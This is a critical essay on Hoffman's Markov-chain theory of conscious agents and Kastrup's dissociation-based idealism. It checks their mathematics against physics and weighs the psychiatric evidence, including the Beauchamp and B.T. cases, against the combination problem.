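The structures come from the study of particle collisions. Physicists predict the results of a collision by calculating scattering amplitudes, numbers that give the probability of each outcome. The usual method adds up many possible processes in spacetime, and for two gluons (the particles that bind quarks together) colliding to produce four, it takes hundreds of pages of algebra. In 1986 Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor found a single-term formula for gluon collisions. In 2013 physicists combined many such shortcuts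 in the amplituhedron, a geometric object whose volume gives the amplitude. They worked it out for a simplified theory with extra symmetries that the known particles don't display.

Decorated permutations label the pieces of this geometry. A permutation rearranges the numbers from 1 to *n*. To decorate it, one adds *n* to the destination whenever a number goes to a smaller one. For example, with *n* = 4, suppose 1 swaps with 3 and 2 swaps with 4. Then 1 goes to 3, 2 goes to 4, 3 goes to 1 + 4 = 5, and 4 goes to 2 + 4 = 6, so the decorated permutation is [3, 4, 5, 6]. A number that stays in place can either keep its value or have *n* added.

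In *Fusions of Consciousness*, Hoffman and colleagues give a rule for turning a Markov chain (a process that follows a Markov kernel step by step) into a decorated permutation. They first sort the states, numbered 1 to *n*, into communicating classes, where two states share a class if the chain can get from each to the other. The rule maps a state to itself if the chain eventually leaves it for good. For any other state, the rule counts upwards from that state, returning to 1 after *n*, until it has reached every member of the state's class, and maps the state to the number where the count stops.

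Their example has nine states, grouped into the classes {1, 5, 8}, {3, 4}, {7, 9}, {2} and {6}. Counting up from 1 covers the whole of its class by 8, so 1 goes to 8. Counting from 5 reaches 8 and then 10, which stands for 1, so 5 goes to 10. Counting from 8 has to continue to 14, which stands for 5, so 8 goes to 14. The whole permutation is [8, 11, 4, 12, 10, 15, 9, 14, 16].

The rule is mathematically well defined, but it discards nearly everything about the agents because it uses only the classes and ignores the probabilities. It assigns [2, 3] to the agent that sees red and green and to every other two-state chain in which each state can lead to the other.

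The rule also can't produce the white-dot diagram, one of the two basic three-particle diagrams from which physicists build all diagrams of this type. The other has a black dot. By the same paper's reading rules, the white dot stands for the permutation that takes 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, and the black dot stands for the reverse. The rule for Markov chains always sends a state to the previous member of its class, so three communicating states give the black dot's permutation, and no three-state chain gives the white dot's.

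Hoffman and his co-authors try to account for both diagrams by conjecturing that the pair corresponds to two patterns of flow among three-state chains, but these patterns depend on probabilities, which the permutation leaves out. They could probably repair the rule, for example by reading the permutation directly from a chain that cycles from 1 to 2 to 3, but they would still have only a label for a diagram. They state the link between particles and communicating classes as a conjecture.

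### Waves and clock hands

Hoffman's other attempt to derive particles uses quantum mechanics, which describes a particle with a wavefunction. In *Traces of Consciousness*, Hoffman, Prakash and Chattopadhyay (2024) attach a counter to a Markov chain and show that certain functions of the result have the same form as the wavefunction of a free particle, which no force acts on.

Their first example is a chain that cycles through four states, from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4 and back to 1. Each state can be given a clock hand, set a quarter turn ahead of the hand at the state before. At every step, all four hands turn back by a quarter turn. The chain moves to a hand that was a quarter turn ahead but has just turned back, so the hand at its current state always points the same way. A function is harmonic if its present value equals the average of its possible values one step later, and the direction of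 these hands is such a function.

In symbols, let *δ* be the position in the cycle, *n* the number of steps so far, *d* the number of positions and *k* a whole number from 1 to *d*. The harmonic functions are

*g*(*δ*, *n*) = exp[2π*i*(*kδ*/*d* − *kn*/*d*)],

and the wavefunction of a free particle moving along a line is

*ψ*(*x*, *t*) = *A* exp[2π*i*(*x*/*λ* − *t*/*T*)],

where *x* is position, *t* is time, *λ* is the wavelength, *T* is the period and *A* is a constant.

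The two match if *δ* is position, *n* is time, and *d*/*k* is both the wavelength *λ* and the period. In quantum mechanics, a particle's momentum is *h*/*λ*. The functions for the four-state cycle, with *k* = 1, 2, 3 and 4, therefore get momenta of *h*/4, *h*/2, 3*h*/4 and *h*. For a massless particle, the energy is the momentum times *c*.

The mathematics is correct, but the likeness to a quantum particle shows only that the chain is periodic. Anything that repeats regularly has harmonic functions of this kind, including the days of the week, which would need seven hands instead of four.

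The momenta aren't really a result either. When *k* = 4, each hand is a full turn ahead of the one before, so all the hands point the same way and the function equals 1 at every position and every step. A constant wavefunction has zero momentum in quantum mechanics, yet this one gets the highest momentum of the four. A hand three quarters of a turn ahead also looks the same as a hand a quarter turn behind, so 3*h*/4 could just as well be *h*/4 in the opposite direction.

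To derive quantum mechanics, Hoffman would have to start with agents and arrive at its rules, such as the Born rule. That rule gives the probability of finding a particle in each place as the squared size of the wavefunction. Instead, he and his co-authors take the wavefunction, Planck's constant and the formula for momentum from physics and decide which parts of the chain should correspond to them. This is an analogy, which may help suggest what to try next.

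They also use it to interpret Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, according to which the more exactly one knows a particle's position, the less exactly one can know its momentum. An observer can find the chain's current position from a single step, but has to watch many steps to find out how many positions there are. The two measurements do conflict, but the interpretation doesn't yet produce the definite numerical limit in Heisenberg's principle.

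### Mass, spin and two small chains

The second example in *Traces of Consciousness* has eight states in four pairs. From either state in a pair, the chain goes to one of the two states in the next pair, each with probability 1/2. It therefore cycles through the pairs as regularly as the first chain cycles through its states, but nobody can predict which member of the next pair it will visit.

Its authors call each set in such a cycle an asymptotic set, because the sets describe the chain's long-run behaviour. Both chains have four. The chains differ in entropy rate, which measures how unpredictable the next state is, in bits per step:

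*H* = −Σ *μ*_*i* *P*_*ij* log₂ *P*_*ij*.

Here *μ*_*i* is the share of time the chain spends in state *i*, *P*_*ij* is the probability of going from *i* to *j*, and the sum runs over all pairs of states. The entropy rate is 0 for the four-state cycle, where every step is certain, and 1 bit per step for the eight-state chain, where every step has two equally likely outcomes.

Hoffman and his co-authors propose that entropy rate appears in spacetime as mass, and that spin, a particle's built-in angular momentum, depends on the determinant of the Markov matrix. A determinant measures how much a matrix stretches or shrinks volumes, and for a Markov matrix it lies between −1 and 1. Under their proposal, a determinant of 1 or −1 gives spin 1, a determinant of 0 gives spin 0, and any other value gives spin 1/2.

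| | Four-state cycle | Eight-state chain |
|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic sets | 4 | 4 |
| Entropy rate | 0 bits per step | 1 bit per step |
| Determinant | −1 | 0 |
| Proposed mass | 0 | 1 unit |
| Proposed spin | 1 | 0 |

The four-state cycle resembles a photon, which is massless and has spin 1. The proposal also fits the fact that massless particles always travel at the speed of light, if one measures a chain's speed by how quickly it gets from one state to another and back. Regular cycles are the fastest chains by this measure, and they have an entropy rate of 0.

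The argument for treating entropy rate as mass is mostly intuitive. Something with many internal interactions should be less open to outside influence, which sounds like inertia, and a state with many connections should have more influence on other states. But the entropy rate measures how unpredictable the next state is, and it is hard to see why unpredictability should make an object harder to accelerate.

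Mass also has no effect on the waves. In quantum mechanics, two free particles with the same wavelength but different masses have waves that oscillate at different rates. The four-state and eight-state chains have exactly the same wavefunctions, although one is supposed to be massless and the other massive. The paper gives a separate formula for the energy of a massive particle, but the energy it gives does not, in general, match the period of the wave.

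The rule for spin conflicts with known particles. A Markov matrix has a determinant of 1 or −1 only if each row has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and then its entropy rate is 0. So the rule allows spin 1 only for massless particles. The W and Z bosons, which carry the weak nuclear force, have spin 1 but are very heavy. Hoffman and his co-authors intend the theory to cover every particle in the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles, so they will have to change the rule for spin, the rule for mass or both.

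Their proposals for momentum are inconsistent. In the comparison with waves, momentum is *h* divided by the number of asymptotic sets when *k* = 1, so a longer cycle has less momentum. Later in the same paper, a massless particle's momentum equals the number of asymptotic sets, so a longer cycle has more. In the 2023 proposal, Hoffman and colleagues set momentum equal to the total number of states, which would be 8 for the eight-state chain.

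### How many states make a proton

A proton is about 1,836 times as heavy as an electron. Hoffman and his co-authors ask how large a matrix would have to be to reach a mass like that. A chain with *n* states has a maximum entropy rate of log₂ *n*, which it reaches when every state leads to every state with equal probability. A rate of about 1,834 bits per step therefore takes 2^1,834 states, or roughly 10^552. For comparison, they put the number of particles in the observable universe at about 10^80.

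The figure of 10^552 states for a proton depends entirely on the unit, so it isn't a prediction until something fixes that unit. It comes from setting the electron's mass at 1 bit per step, the most that a two-state chain can have. If the electron had half a bit per step, a proton would need about 10^276 states, and if it had a hundredth of a bit, about 340,000.

A chain that reaches the maximum also has a determinant of 0, because all its rows are the same. The rule would give it spin 0, but a proton has spin 1/2. Changing the probabilities very slightly can make the determinant non-zero, which gives the proton the correct spin. But this also means that almost every matrix chosen at random has spin 1/2, and that a particle has spin 0 only if its matrix has a determinant of exactly 0.

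### Slow clocks and short samples

In the 2025 essay *Consciousness And Its Spacetime Headset*, Hoffman tries to explain special relativity with an observer's trace. A trace is what remains of a chain when an observer ignores some of its states. Suppose a light cycles through red, green, blue and yellow. Fran can't see blue and Sid can't see green. Each has a counter that goes up by one whenever they see a colour, so both counters go up by three in every cycle. But Fran can detect only two of Sid's three counts, because she misses blue, and Sid can detect only two of hers, because he misses green. Each finds that the other's counter runs slow. In special relativity, two observers moving past each other likewise each find that the other's clock runs slow.

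Hoffman takes the distance between two states to be the square root of the commute time, the average number of steps from one to the other and back. The mathematicians Peter Doyle and Jean Steiner had shown that this quantity behaves like ordinary distance. To make clocks and rulers change by the same factor, he takes clock time to be the square root of the number of counts. Fran then sees Sid's clock run at √(2/3), or about 82%, the rate of her own. Relativity gives the same figure for a clock moving at 58% of the speed of light. But nothing in the example moves at that speed. One would have to choose it to fit the slowing, which relativity instead derives from the speed.

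The square root creates another problem. A clock would read 10 after 100 counts but only about 14 after 200, so the second 100 counts would add less time than the first 100. The comparison with quantum waves also used the number of steps itself as time. Hoffman needs one definition of time that works for both the clock and the comparison.

The most detailed plan for a test concerns the inside of the proton. When physicists probe a proton over very short timescales, they find mostly gluons, which are massless. Over longer timescales they find more quarks, which have mass. The 2023 proposal is to start with a very large Markov matrix, take traces of it, sample them for different numbers of steps and compare the results with measurements. In one of its examples, the true probabilities of moving between two states are 0.14, 0.86, 0.52 and 0.48. A sample of three steps reads 1, 2, 1. In that sample,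 state 1 always leads to 2 and state 2 always leads to 1, so the entropy rate seems to be 0. Short samples therefore produce apparently massless particles, and longer ones produce particles with mass.

Hoffman and colleagues find this encouraging, but short samples of any random process look more regular than the process is. Someone who tossed a coin three times and got heads, tails, heads might think that it always alternates. A good numerical match would be more impressive, although the method has many free parameters. Hoffman and colleagues expect to need a matrix with thousands or millions of rows, and a matrix with a thousand rows has 999,000 adjustable probabilities. In 2024 they reported that the computer experiments were under way.

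### The eight conjectures

The Trace Institute's programme is an attempt to recover the rest of physics by the same means. Its draft whitepaper lists eight conjectures:

| Subject | Conjecture |
|---|---|
| Special relativity | As cycles get longer, they converge to the flat spacetime of special relativity. |
| General relativity | Some special class of other chains converges to curved spacetime. |
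| The Big Bang and cosmic inflation | The history of the universe has the properties of a long sample of a trace. |
| The Planck scale | Spacetime fails there because higher energy means observing a trace with more states. |
| Wavefunctions and the Born rule | Both follow from the long-run behaviour of chains with counters. |
| Elementary particles | Each particle in the Standard Model corresponds to a class of chains. |
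| Scattering amplitudes | They are properties of sample paths of the right chains. |
| Entanglement | Some traces that share no states, but come from the same larger chain, appear as entangled particles. |

Most of these conjectures suggest where a result might be found but don't specify the result. The conjecture about general relativity, for example, doesn't identify the class of chains, so nobody could yet prove or refute it.

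The conjecture about special relativity is more definite, but it has a problem with distance. In a cycle of *n* states, it takes *n* steps to go from any state to any other and back, so by Hoffman's measure all the states are equally far apart. Three-dimensional space has room for only four equidistant points, the corners of a triangular pyramid, and each further point needs another dimension. Longer cycles therefore seem to produce too many dimensions for a world with three of space and one of time. Hoffman may have some other construction in mind, but he needs to explain how the extra dimensions disappear.

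The scattering conjecture includes a more specific claim about associahedra, a family of many-sided shapes that physicists use to simplify certain calculations. The whitepaper suggests that these shapes are contained in the shape formed by all Markov matrices of a given size. If that only means they fit inside it, the claim is trivially true, because any associahedron fits inside a Markov matrix shape with enough dimensions. To say something about physics, the Institute would have to specify how they fit and why.

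The whitepaper also describes mismatches between human experience and the mathematics. The chains it uses return to the same states repeatedly, whereas people may never have exactly the same experience twice. People experience time as flowing in one direction, but some Markov processes look the same forwards and backwards. Hoffman and his co-authors have suggested an origin for the direction of time. They prove that if a Markov process is statistically steady and its starting state is known, uncertainty about its later states never decreases. The theorem is sound, but it applies equally to shuffling a pack of cards.

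*Traces of Consciousness* asks whether success with physics would only mean that the theory was a deeper physical theory. It replies that the theory is one "from consciousness", not of consciousness, because it takes experience as its starting point and doesn't try to explain it. A physicalist could accept this and, if the matrices ever did yield the Standard Model, use them without supposing that their states were experiences.

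## How one mind becomes many, or many become one

When Ana eats a lemon in a yellow kitchen, she sees the yellow and tastes the sourness in one experience. Ben, sitting opposite her, feels none of it. Hoffman has to explain why Ana's experience is unified, since he starts with many minds, and Kastrup, who starts with one, has to explain why Ben can't share it.

### Feelings that do not add up

William James argued that putting feelings together doesn't make a bigger feeling. In a passage that Hoffman and colleagues quote, he imagines someone shuffling a hundred feelings and packing them as tightly as possible. Each remains what it was and contains no awareness of the others. If a feeling of the whole group appeared, it would be a hundred-and-first feeling and a completely new fact. James allowed that, by a law of nature, it might appear whenever the hundred came together, but he thought nobody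 could deduce it from them.

In James's other example, twelve men each learn one word of a twelve-word sentence and think about it as hard as they can. Whether they stand in a row or crowd together, nobody is thinking the whole sentence. James took talk of the spirit of an age as a figure of speech, because "private minds do not agglomerate into a higher compound mind".

The example still works if the men communicate, as neurons do. Suppose eleven of them say their words aloud and the twelfth listens. He grasps the sentence because he heard the words. The other men's thoughts helped to cause his thought, but they did not become parts of it. A panpsychist who thinks that Ana's experience consists of simpler experiences needs them to be parts of it.

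### Red, blue and purple

In 2014 the philosopher Sam Coleman made what Kastrup considers perhaps the best argument against panpsychism. Coleman thinks of a subject as a point of view with its own private field of experience. He uses "combination" for cases like hydrogen and oxygen forming water, where the atoms change but still exist in the molecule.

Suppose a small subject who sees only red combines with another who sees only blue to form a subject who sees purple. The colours may have survived in an altered form, but the points of view have not, because one consisted in seeing only red and the other in seeing only blue, and the new subject does neither. So the small subjects don't exist in the large one the way atoms exist in a molecule.

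A panpsychist could reply that the small subjects disappear when the large one forms. William Seager proposed something like this, in which the new state absorbs the old ones. Coleman answers that points of view have nothing to contribute to a single successor, because each is by nature isolated from the others. The appearance of the large subject would then be as mysterious as the appearance of a mind in mindless matter, a mystery panpsychists had hoped to avoid.

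A better reply is that the small subjects still see their own colours while the large subject sees purple. This isn't contradictory, because "only red" describes a small subject and not the large one. But the subject who sees purple is then a third subject, and nothing about the other two explains why it exists, which was James's objection.

### Starting from one mind

Coleman's difficulties also arise in reverse, when one mind divides into many. Suppose that universal consciousness sees both red and blue, and that it divides into Ana, who sees only red, and Ben, who sees only blue. If the original subject survives, a point of view that excludes blue has to be part of one that includes it. If it doesn't survive, there are now two minds instead of one.

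Starting from one mind has the advantage that the all-inclusive experience exists from the beginning, so a cosmopsychist doesn't have to explain how James's hundred-and-first feeling arises. The cosmopsychist must instead explain how the other hundred arise from it.

Itay Shani explains new subjects in terms of focus. When a vortex forms in the conscious ocean he describes, experience there becomes more intense and concentrates within fairly definite limits. The new subject is so absorbed in its own experiences that it remains unaware of what connects it to everything else.

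Kastrup objects that focus doesn't make anything private. While he concentrates on the letters he is typing, he still sees the rest of the room at the edge of his vision. He also doubts that an electron's inner life is rich enough to absorb it. Both objections are good, but the first is more important because it applies to people too. Ana can shift her attention from her lemon to the clock, but she won't notice Ben's headache wherever she directs it.

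Kastrup therefore replaces focus with dissociation, which he describes as a break in the links by which one mental content calls up another. He argues that psychiatrists have seen dissociation divide a human mind into several subjects, so it could also divide a universal mind. Because Ana and Ben are conscious at the same time, he needs the dissociated subjects to be conscious at the same time too.

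### Miss Beauchamp and Sally

His evidence for simultaneous subjects comes partly from Morton Prince's patient Christine Beauchamp, a college student with severe nervous exhaustion. Prince said in a 1900 report that he had studied her for at least three years and spent hundreds of hours on the case. Myers reprints a shortened version of the report in *Human Personality And Its Survival Of Bodily Death*. Prince later made her famous in *The Dissociation of a Personality* (1908).

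One of Miss Beauchamp's other personalities, Sally, did what she could to annoy her. According to a summary in the University of Oregon's *Dissociation and Trauma Archives*, Sally wrote her letters and once got her lost in the country. A third personality appeared in 1899 after a disturbing incident. Prince at first took it for the real Miss Beauchamp but soon changed his mind.

Kastrup cites Edward Kelly and others, who later wrote that Sally stayed active even when she was not dealing with the world. He also cites the philosopher Stephen Braude, who describes alters that struggle for control of the body and play tricks on one another.

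If Sally was conscious while Miss Beauchamp was in charge, one person's mind contained two subjects at once. But Prince could learn what Sally had experienced only from what she said or wrote afterwards. Sally may have been conscious all along, or she may later have recalled events that only Miss Beauchamp had experienced and mistaken the memories for her own. The struggles for control are also ambiguous, because a habit can interfere with what someone is trying to do without there being a second subject. For example, a person may drive to their old address by mistake.

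Prince may also have influenced what he saw. According to *Jung's complex theory*, a book chapter that discusses the case, he failed to notice that his words and actions might be suggesting his patient's behaviour and shaping her memories. The chapter adds that *The Three Faces of Eve* and *Sybil*, two popular accounts of multiple personality, drew on Prince's book as a guide to observation and treatment. If so, those cases don't independently confirm his.

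### Blind and sighted in one body

Hans Strasburger and Bruno Waldvogel describe a more striking case in *Sight and blindness in the same person* (2015). Their patient, B.T., had lived for 15 years with a mistaken diagnosis of cortical blindness, which results from damage to the brain's visual areas. During psychotherapy she began to see again, but at first only in some of her personality states. She could switch between sight and blindness within seconds.

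Strasburger and Waldvogel measured B.T.'s visual evoked potentials, the electrical responses that a visual stimulus produces in the brain. The responses were normal and stable when she was in a sighted state and absent when she was in a blind state.

The blogger Neuroskeptic reports in *Multiple Personalities, Blindness and the Brain* that B.T. had lost her sight after an accident at the age of 20, and that in therapy she showed ten identities that differed in name, age, gender and voice. An experienced tester watched her to make sure she looked at the stimuli. In an earlier test, soon after she went blind, doctors had checked this with infrared eye-tracking and also found no response. She could conceivably have blurred her vision by defocusing her eyes, but the blurring would have had to be extreme because the stimuli were large and bright. Neuroskeptic still wanted a test to rule this out.

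Strasburger, Waldvogel and colleagues (2010) reported in *Suppression of afferent visual information in a patient with dissociative identity disorder* that brain scans showed B.T.'s thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes, and primary visual cortex were inactive in the blind state and normally active in the sighted one. They concluded that B.T.'s brain stopped visual signals at the thalamus.

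Kastrup takes the case as strong evidence of the "literally blinding power of dissociation". It is good evidence that a psychological state can block sight, but he needs a case where one subject has an experience that another can't reach, as when Ben's headache continues while Ana is unaware of it. On his own theory, brain activity is what experience looks like from outside. If the visual areas are inactive while a blind alter is in charge, he should conclude that nobody in B.T. is seeing anything at that moment. The case therefore shows only that vision stops and starts again.

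B.T. may also be unusual. *A Unique Case of Psychogenic Blindness and Multiple Personality* (2026) cites a 2001 study of 72 patients with psychogenic blindness, all of whom had normal evoked potentials. Signals apparently reached their visual cortex although they reported seeing nothing. Those patients might fit Kastrup's theory better, because he could say they had visual experiences that the reporting part of the mind couldn't reach. But a physicalist could say that the signals were processed without any experience, which would produce the same evoked potentials.

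### Patients and actors

Kastrup's third piece of evidence is *Dissociative Part-Dependent Resting-State Activity in Dissociative Identity Disorder* (Schlumpf, Reinders and colleagues, 2014), which compared 15 women with the disorder to 15 actresses of similar age and education. Each patient had learned in therapy to switch on request between two parts. The "apparently normal part" handles daily life and avoids traumatic memories, while the "emotional part" is fixated on them. The actresses read about these parts, watched a video of a patient switching, invented a pair of their own and practised at least three times.

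Each woman lay in a scanner with her eyes closed, first as the normal part and then as the emotional part, while the researchers measured blood flow in her brain for five minutes. They discarded some data, mostly because of movement or poor signals, and analysed the data from 11 patients and 12 actresses.

Patients had more blood flow as the emotional part than as the normal part in brain areas that deal with bodily sensation, movement and thoughts about oneself. The actresses instead had more activity in visual areas when playing the normal part, and more in areas associated with empathy when playing the emotional part. This fits their reports that they had pictured another person and tried to feel what she felt. But the thalamus was the only area where patients had more blood flow as the normal part, and the actresses showed a similar difference there.

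The study was small, and the researchers used lenient statistics. They adjusted their threshold for the five planned comparisons but not for the thousands of points in each brain image, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Thirteen of the 15 patients took medication. Schlumpf and colleagues admit that the task also differed between the groups, because the patients only had to rest, while the actresses had to rest and act at once. They therefore added 15 healthy women who simply rested, and whose blood flow also differed from the patients'.

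Kastrup concludes that dissociation has a recognisable appearance from outside, and that living bodies are the appearance of dissociation in universal consciousness. The first claim is plausible but doesn't much support the second. Depression and stage fright presumably also show up on brain scans, and, as Hankins pointed out, a patient's personalities don't have separate bodies. The scans also provide little evidence about whether two subjects can be conscious at once, because the researchers measured the personalities one after the other. They repeated three runs because the wrong personality had appeared or another had also been active, but they relied on the patients to report this.

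### A disputed disorder

Some psychologists think that suggestion, fantasy and role-playing produce dissociative identity disorder. Schlumpf and colleagues reject this view, known as the sociocognitive model, and attribute the disorder to severe trauma. They argue that patients aren't especially prone to fantasy and that no study has shown these factors to cause it. They also cite an experiment in which patients listened to accounts of their own traumatic memories. The patients' heart rate and blood pressure rose when they were in the emotional part of their personality, but in the normal part they reacted much as they did to a neutral memory. *Fact or Factitious?* compared 11 patients with 18 healthy women who simulated the two parts, 10 of them highly prone to fantasy. According to Schlumpf and colleagues, neither these 10 women nor the other eight could reproduce the patients' reactions.

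These results count against the idea that patients are acting. They are weaker evidence against the sociocognitive model, which doesn't require patients to pretend. Someone who comes to believe over years of therapy that she contains several people may react very differently from an actress who has practised three times.

The samples also probably overlap, so several papers may describe the same few women. *Functional Neuroimaging in Dissociative Disorders*, a systematic review, lists another study by Schlumpf's group with 15 patients whose average age was 43.3, exactly as in the comparison with actors. It also lists a 2016 study with the same group sizes as *Fact or Factitious?*.

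In the Scientific American article *Could Multiple Personality Disorder Explain Life, the Universe and Everything?*, Kastrup, the psychotherapist Adam Crabtree and the researcher Edward Kelly argue that the disorder is real. They cite the many severe cases Crabtree has treated over 30 years and a large literature on how separate the personalities feel. They also note that cases came in waves, from the 1880s to the 1920s and from the 1960s to the late 1990s. A sceptic would say that this looks like the influence of culture, though doctors' willingness to make the diagnosis may also have changed.

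If the sociocognitive model is correct, a simpler description than Kastrup's becomes more likely, in which one subject comes to think, remember and behave as if she were several. Kastrup would still have his example, though, if suggestion could really make one subject into two.

### One brain, several personalities

Even if alters are separate subjects, a physicalist can explain them by the brain they share. If one set of processes in a brain can produce a subject, two sets might produce two, without any subject having to split. *A Unique Case of Psychogenic Blindness and Multiple Personality* likewise treats B.T.'s blindness as the brain affecting itself.

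Kastrup can answer that the brain is only what the patient's mind looks like, so the physicalist is describing the same division from outside. This answer is consistent, but it means the disorder is evidence for his account of universal consciousness only to someone who already accepts his account of the brain. Anyone else can attribute the disorder to unusual activity in the patient's brain, but universal consciousness had no brain before the first alter formed.

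Treatment raises another problem because, according to Schlumpf and colleagues, therapists try to integrate the dissociated parts. If the parts are subjects, successful therapy turns several subjects into one. Yet Kastrup rejects panpsychism using Coleman's argument that points of view can't combine. He could say that the alters' points of view end and the original one returns, but then a panpsychist could say the same about particles, as Seager did. If the alters were never separate subjects, Kastrup avoids this problem but loses his evidence that one subject can divide.

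Kastrup calls dissociation a potential solution. The psychiatric cases at most make this solution conceivable, but they don't show that a mind can divide in the way his theory requires.

### Suspense and the answer

Suppose Ana is waiting anxiously for a medical test result, and Ben, her doctor, has just read that she is well. If universal consciousness has all their experiences, it has both Ana's suspense and Ben's knowledge. It is hard to see how anyone could feel real suspense about something they already know.

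One might answer that ignorance isn't an experience, so universal consciousness can have Ana's experiences without her ignorance. This answer works for the yellow of the kitchen, which could look the same to someone who also saw other things. But suspense, surprise, hope and many kinds of fear depend on not knowing. If universal consciousness feels them as Ana does, it must in some way not know what Ben knows.

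Kastrup can say that dissociation separates Ana's suspense from Ben's knowledge, much as someone can know a friend's birthday and today's date without connecting them. But a person who makes that connection is the same person who had failed to make it. If no point of view includes both Ana's suspense and Ben's knowledge, it isn't clear in what sense a single subject has them.

Kastrup answers that Ana and Ben share the sense of being an "I". He takes this from Shani, who holds that every smaller subject gets from the cosmos the capacity for experience and an implicit sense of being the one to whom things appear. Subjects differ only in the pattern of activity in their own regions. For Kastrup, an alter's separation is an illusion.

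Meacham (2016), in *Idealism, Process and Mind-At-Large*, reads Kastrup as treating each alter as something like a little piece of universal consciousness. He suggests instead that a single experiencer looks out of every creature, an idea he finds in the *Bhagavad Gita*, where Krishna calls himself the knower in every body. Kastrup's remarks about the shared "I" are close to this idea.

Each version has a problem. If Ana is a piece of universal consciousness, it has her experiences only as a country has its citizens' opinions, and it needn't be a subject at all. If Ana and Ben are the same experiencer, that experiencer is both anxious and fully informed, and the illusion of separation has to explain why it doesn't notice. But someone has to be under the illusion. Universal consciousness would have to be under it as Ana but not as everything else, and that is the limited point of view Kastrup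 set out to explain.

Shani's idea that small subjects are absorbed in their own concerns might explain why Ana doesn't notice the cosmos, but not why the cosmos can feel her suspense. The philosopher Miri Albahari, who draws on Advaita Vedanta, avoids this conflict by denying that universal consciousness is a subject. She holds that it has no point of view and no division between experiencer and experienced. No cosmic subject therefore has to be anxious and informed at once, which is an advantage over Kastrup's position. But Albahari then has to explain how any point of view could arise from a consciousness that has none, and this may be as hard as explaining how a large point of view could contain small ones.

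### Combining two agents

Hoffman combines conscious agents mathematically by forming a joint kernel, a single table of probabilities for both of them. Suppose one agent can see red or green and another can taste sweet or sour. The combined agent has four possible experiences: red with sweet, red with sour, green with sweet and green with sour. If the agents don't influence each other, their probabilities multiply. For example, if the first has a 0.3 probability of going from red to green and the second has a 0.5 probability of going from sweet to sour, the combined agent has a 0.15 probability of going from red with sweet to green with sour.

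Hoffman and colleagues show that a combination of this kind satisfies their definition of a conscious agent. They then apply it to two agents much like Coleman's subjects, one that can experience only red and one that can experience only green. They say the combined agent has two possible experiences, red and green, with this table:

| | Red next | Green next |
|---|---|---|
| Red now | 1 − *x* | *x* |
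| Green now | *y* | 1 − *y* |

If *x* and *y* are both 0, the agents don't interact. Otherwise red can lead to green or green to red. Hoffman and colleagues take it as an axiom that agents can combine with any values of *x* and *y* between 0 and 1, and conjecture that they could derive this from a suitable network.

But this table doesn't follow from their own rule. Two agents with one experience each have only one possible pair, red with green, so the joint kernel should have one row and one column. Hoffman and colleagues instead put the two lists of experiences end to end. As a result, their combined agent sees red at some moments and green at others but never both together. James wanted to know how separate feelings could become one, and this agent never has a combined feeling. The example with colours and tastes does contain combined experiences, but only because Hoffman and colleagues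 assume in their rule that for any two agents there is a third that has both their experiences at once.

### From rank 2 to rank 1

Hoffman and colleagues also want to show how agents can fuse into a simpler agent with a new experience. In the table above, the rows usually differ, so the present colour affects the next one. Such a matrix has rank 2, meaning that it has two independent rows. If *x* and *y* add up to 1, the rows are the same, the next colour no longer depends on the present one, and the rank is 1. Hoffman and colleagues interpret this drop in rank as fusion, in which the two agents become one and a single new experience replaces red and green.

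They show that most kernels move towards rank 1 when multiplied by themselves. Suppose *x* is 0.2 and *y* is 0.3. Squaring the matrix gives the probabilities two steps ahead, and squaring the result twice more gives those for four and then eight steps.

| Steps ahead | Chance of red, starting from red | Chance of red, starting from green |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.563 |
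| 8 | 0.602 | 0.598 |
| Limit | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In the limit, both rows are 0.6 for red and 0.4 for green. Hoffman and colleagues treat each such mixture as a different new experience. Two agents have a line of possible fusions, from pure red to pure green, and three agents with red, green and blue have a triangle.

The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't change the agents. Someone who looks at the process only every eighth step will find that the last colour they saw hardly helps them predict the next one, but from one step to the next, red is still followed by red 80% of the time. A chain can also have rank 1 from the start, as repeated tosses of a biased coin do, and a 60% chance of heads doesn't create a third outcome that mixes heads and tails. The drop in rank doesn't show that anyone sees a new colour, though Hoffman and colleagues can propose that a mixture of probabilities is one.

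### Red and green without blue

The trace order in *Traces of Consciousness* is a more natural model of how one mind might contain others. The paper's example is an agent that sees red, green and blue with these probabilities:

| | Red next | Green next | Blue next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red now | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Green now | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Blue now | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Now suppose someone watches this sequence but pays attention only to red and green. They see red, miss any blues that follow, and then see red or green. To find the probabilities, one has to work out where the blues lead. From blue, the sequence eventually goes to red or green in the ratio 4 to 5, so it reaches red with probability 4/9 and green with probability 5/9. The chance that the watcher sees red after red is therefore the chance of going there directly plus the chance of going through blue:

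0.2 + 0.5 × 4/9 = 0.422.

The same calculation for the other cases gives the trace:

| | Red next | Green next |
|---|---|---|
| Red now | 0.422 | 0.578 |
| Green now | 0.678 | 0.322 |

The paper prints 0.707 and 0.293 in the second row, but its formula gives the numbers above.

One kernel is below another in the trace order if it is a trace of the other. In that case, Hoffman and his co-authors say that the smaller agent observes the larger one. The observer is always part of what it observes, and it gets something right about the whole, such as the long-run ratio of red to green. The full sequence is red about 36% of the time and green about 31%, and the observer sees red 54% of the time and green 46%.

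Hoffman and his co-authors say this theory is powerful for addressing the combination problem and gives idealists a formal account of dissociation. They compare it with an image from the philosopher F. C. S. Schiller, who suggested in 1906 that individual minds are like islands that are the tops of one submerged mountain range and would be continuous again if the water fell. In the trace order, each choice of states to watch corresponds to a different island.

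Unlike Kastrup's graph, the model captures how a limited view of a process depends on the parts that remain out of view. But it has the weakness that Kastrup found in Shani's theory. The paper introduces its example as one person who decides to ignore blue, and ignoring blue doesn't create a second person. Similarly, you can take the trace of a weather record by leaving out the rainy days. The resulting table correctly shows how often sun follows cloud on the remaining days, but it doesn't create an observer who has never seen rain.

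Traces also do not make experiences private. The agent with three colours has one trace on red and green and another on red and blue. Whenever it sees red, both traces include that moment, so two supposed observers share the experience. If the traces have no colours in common, the observers' experiences are separate, but only one observer can have an experience at a time. While the agent sees red, an observer limited to green and blue sees nothing. B.T.'s blind and sighted states alternated in this way, but Ana and Ben are conscious at the same time.

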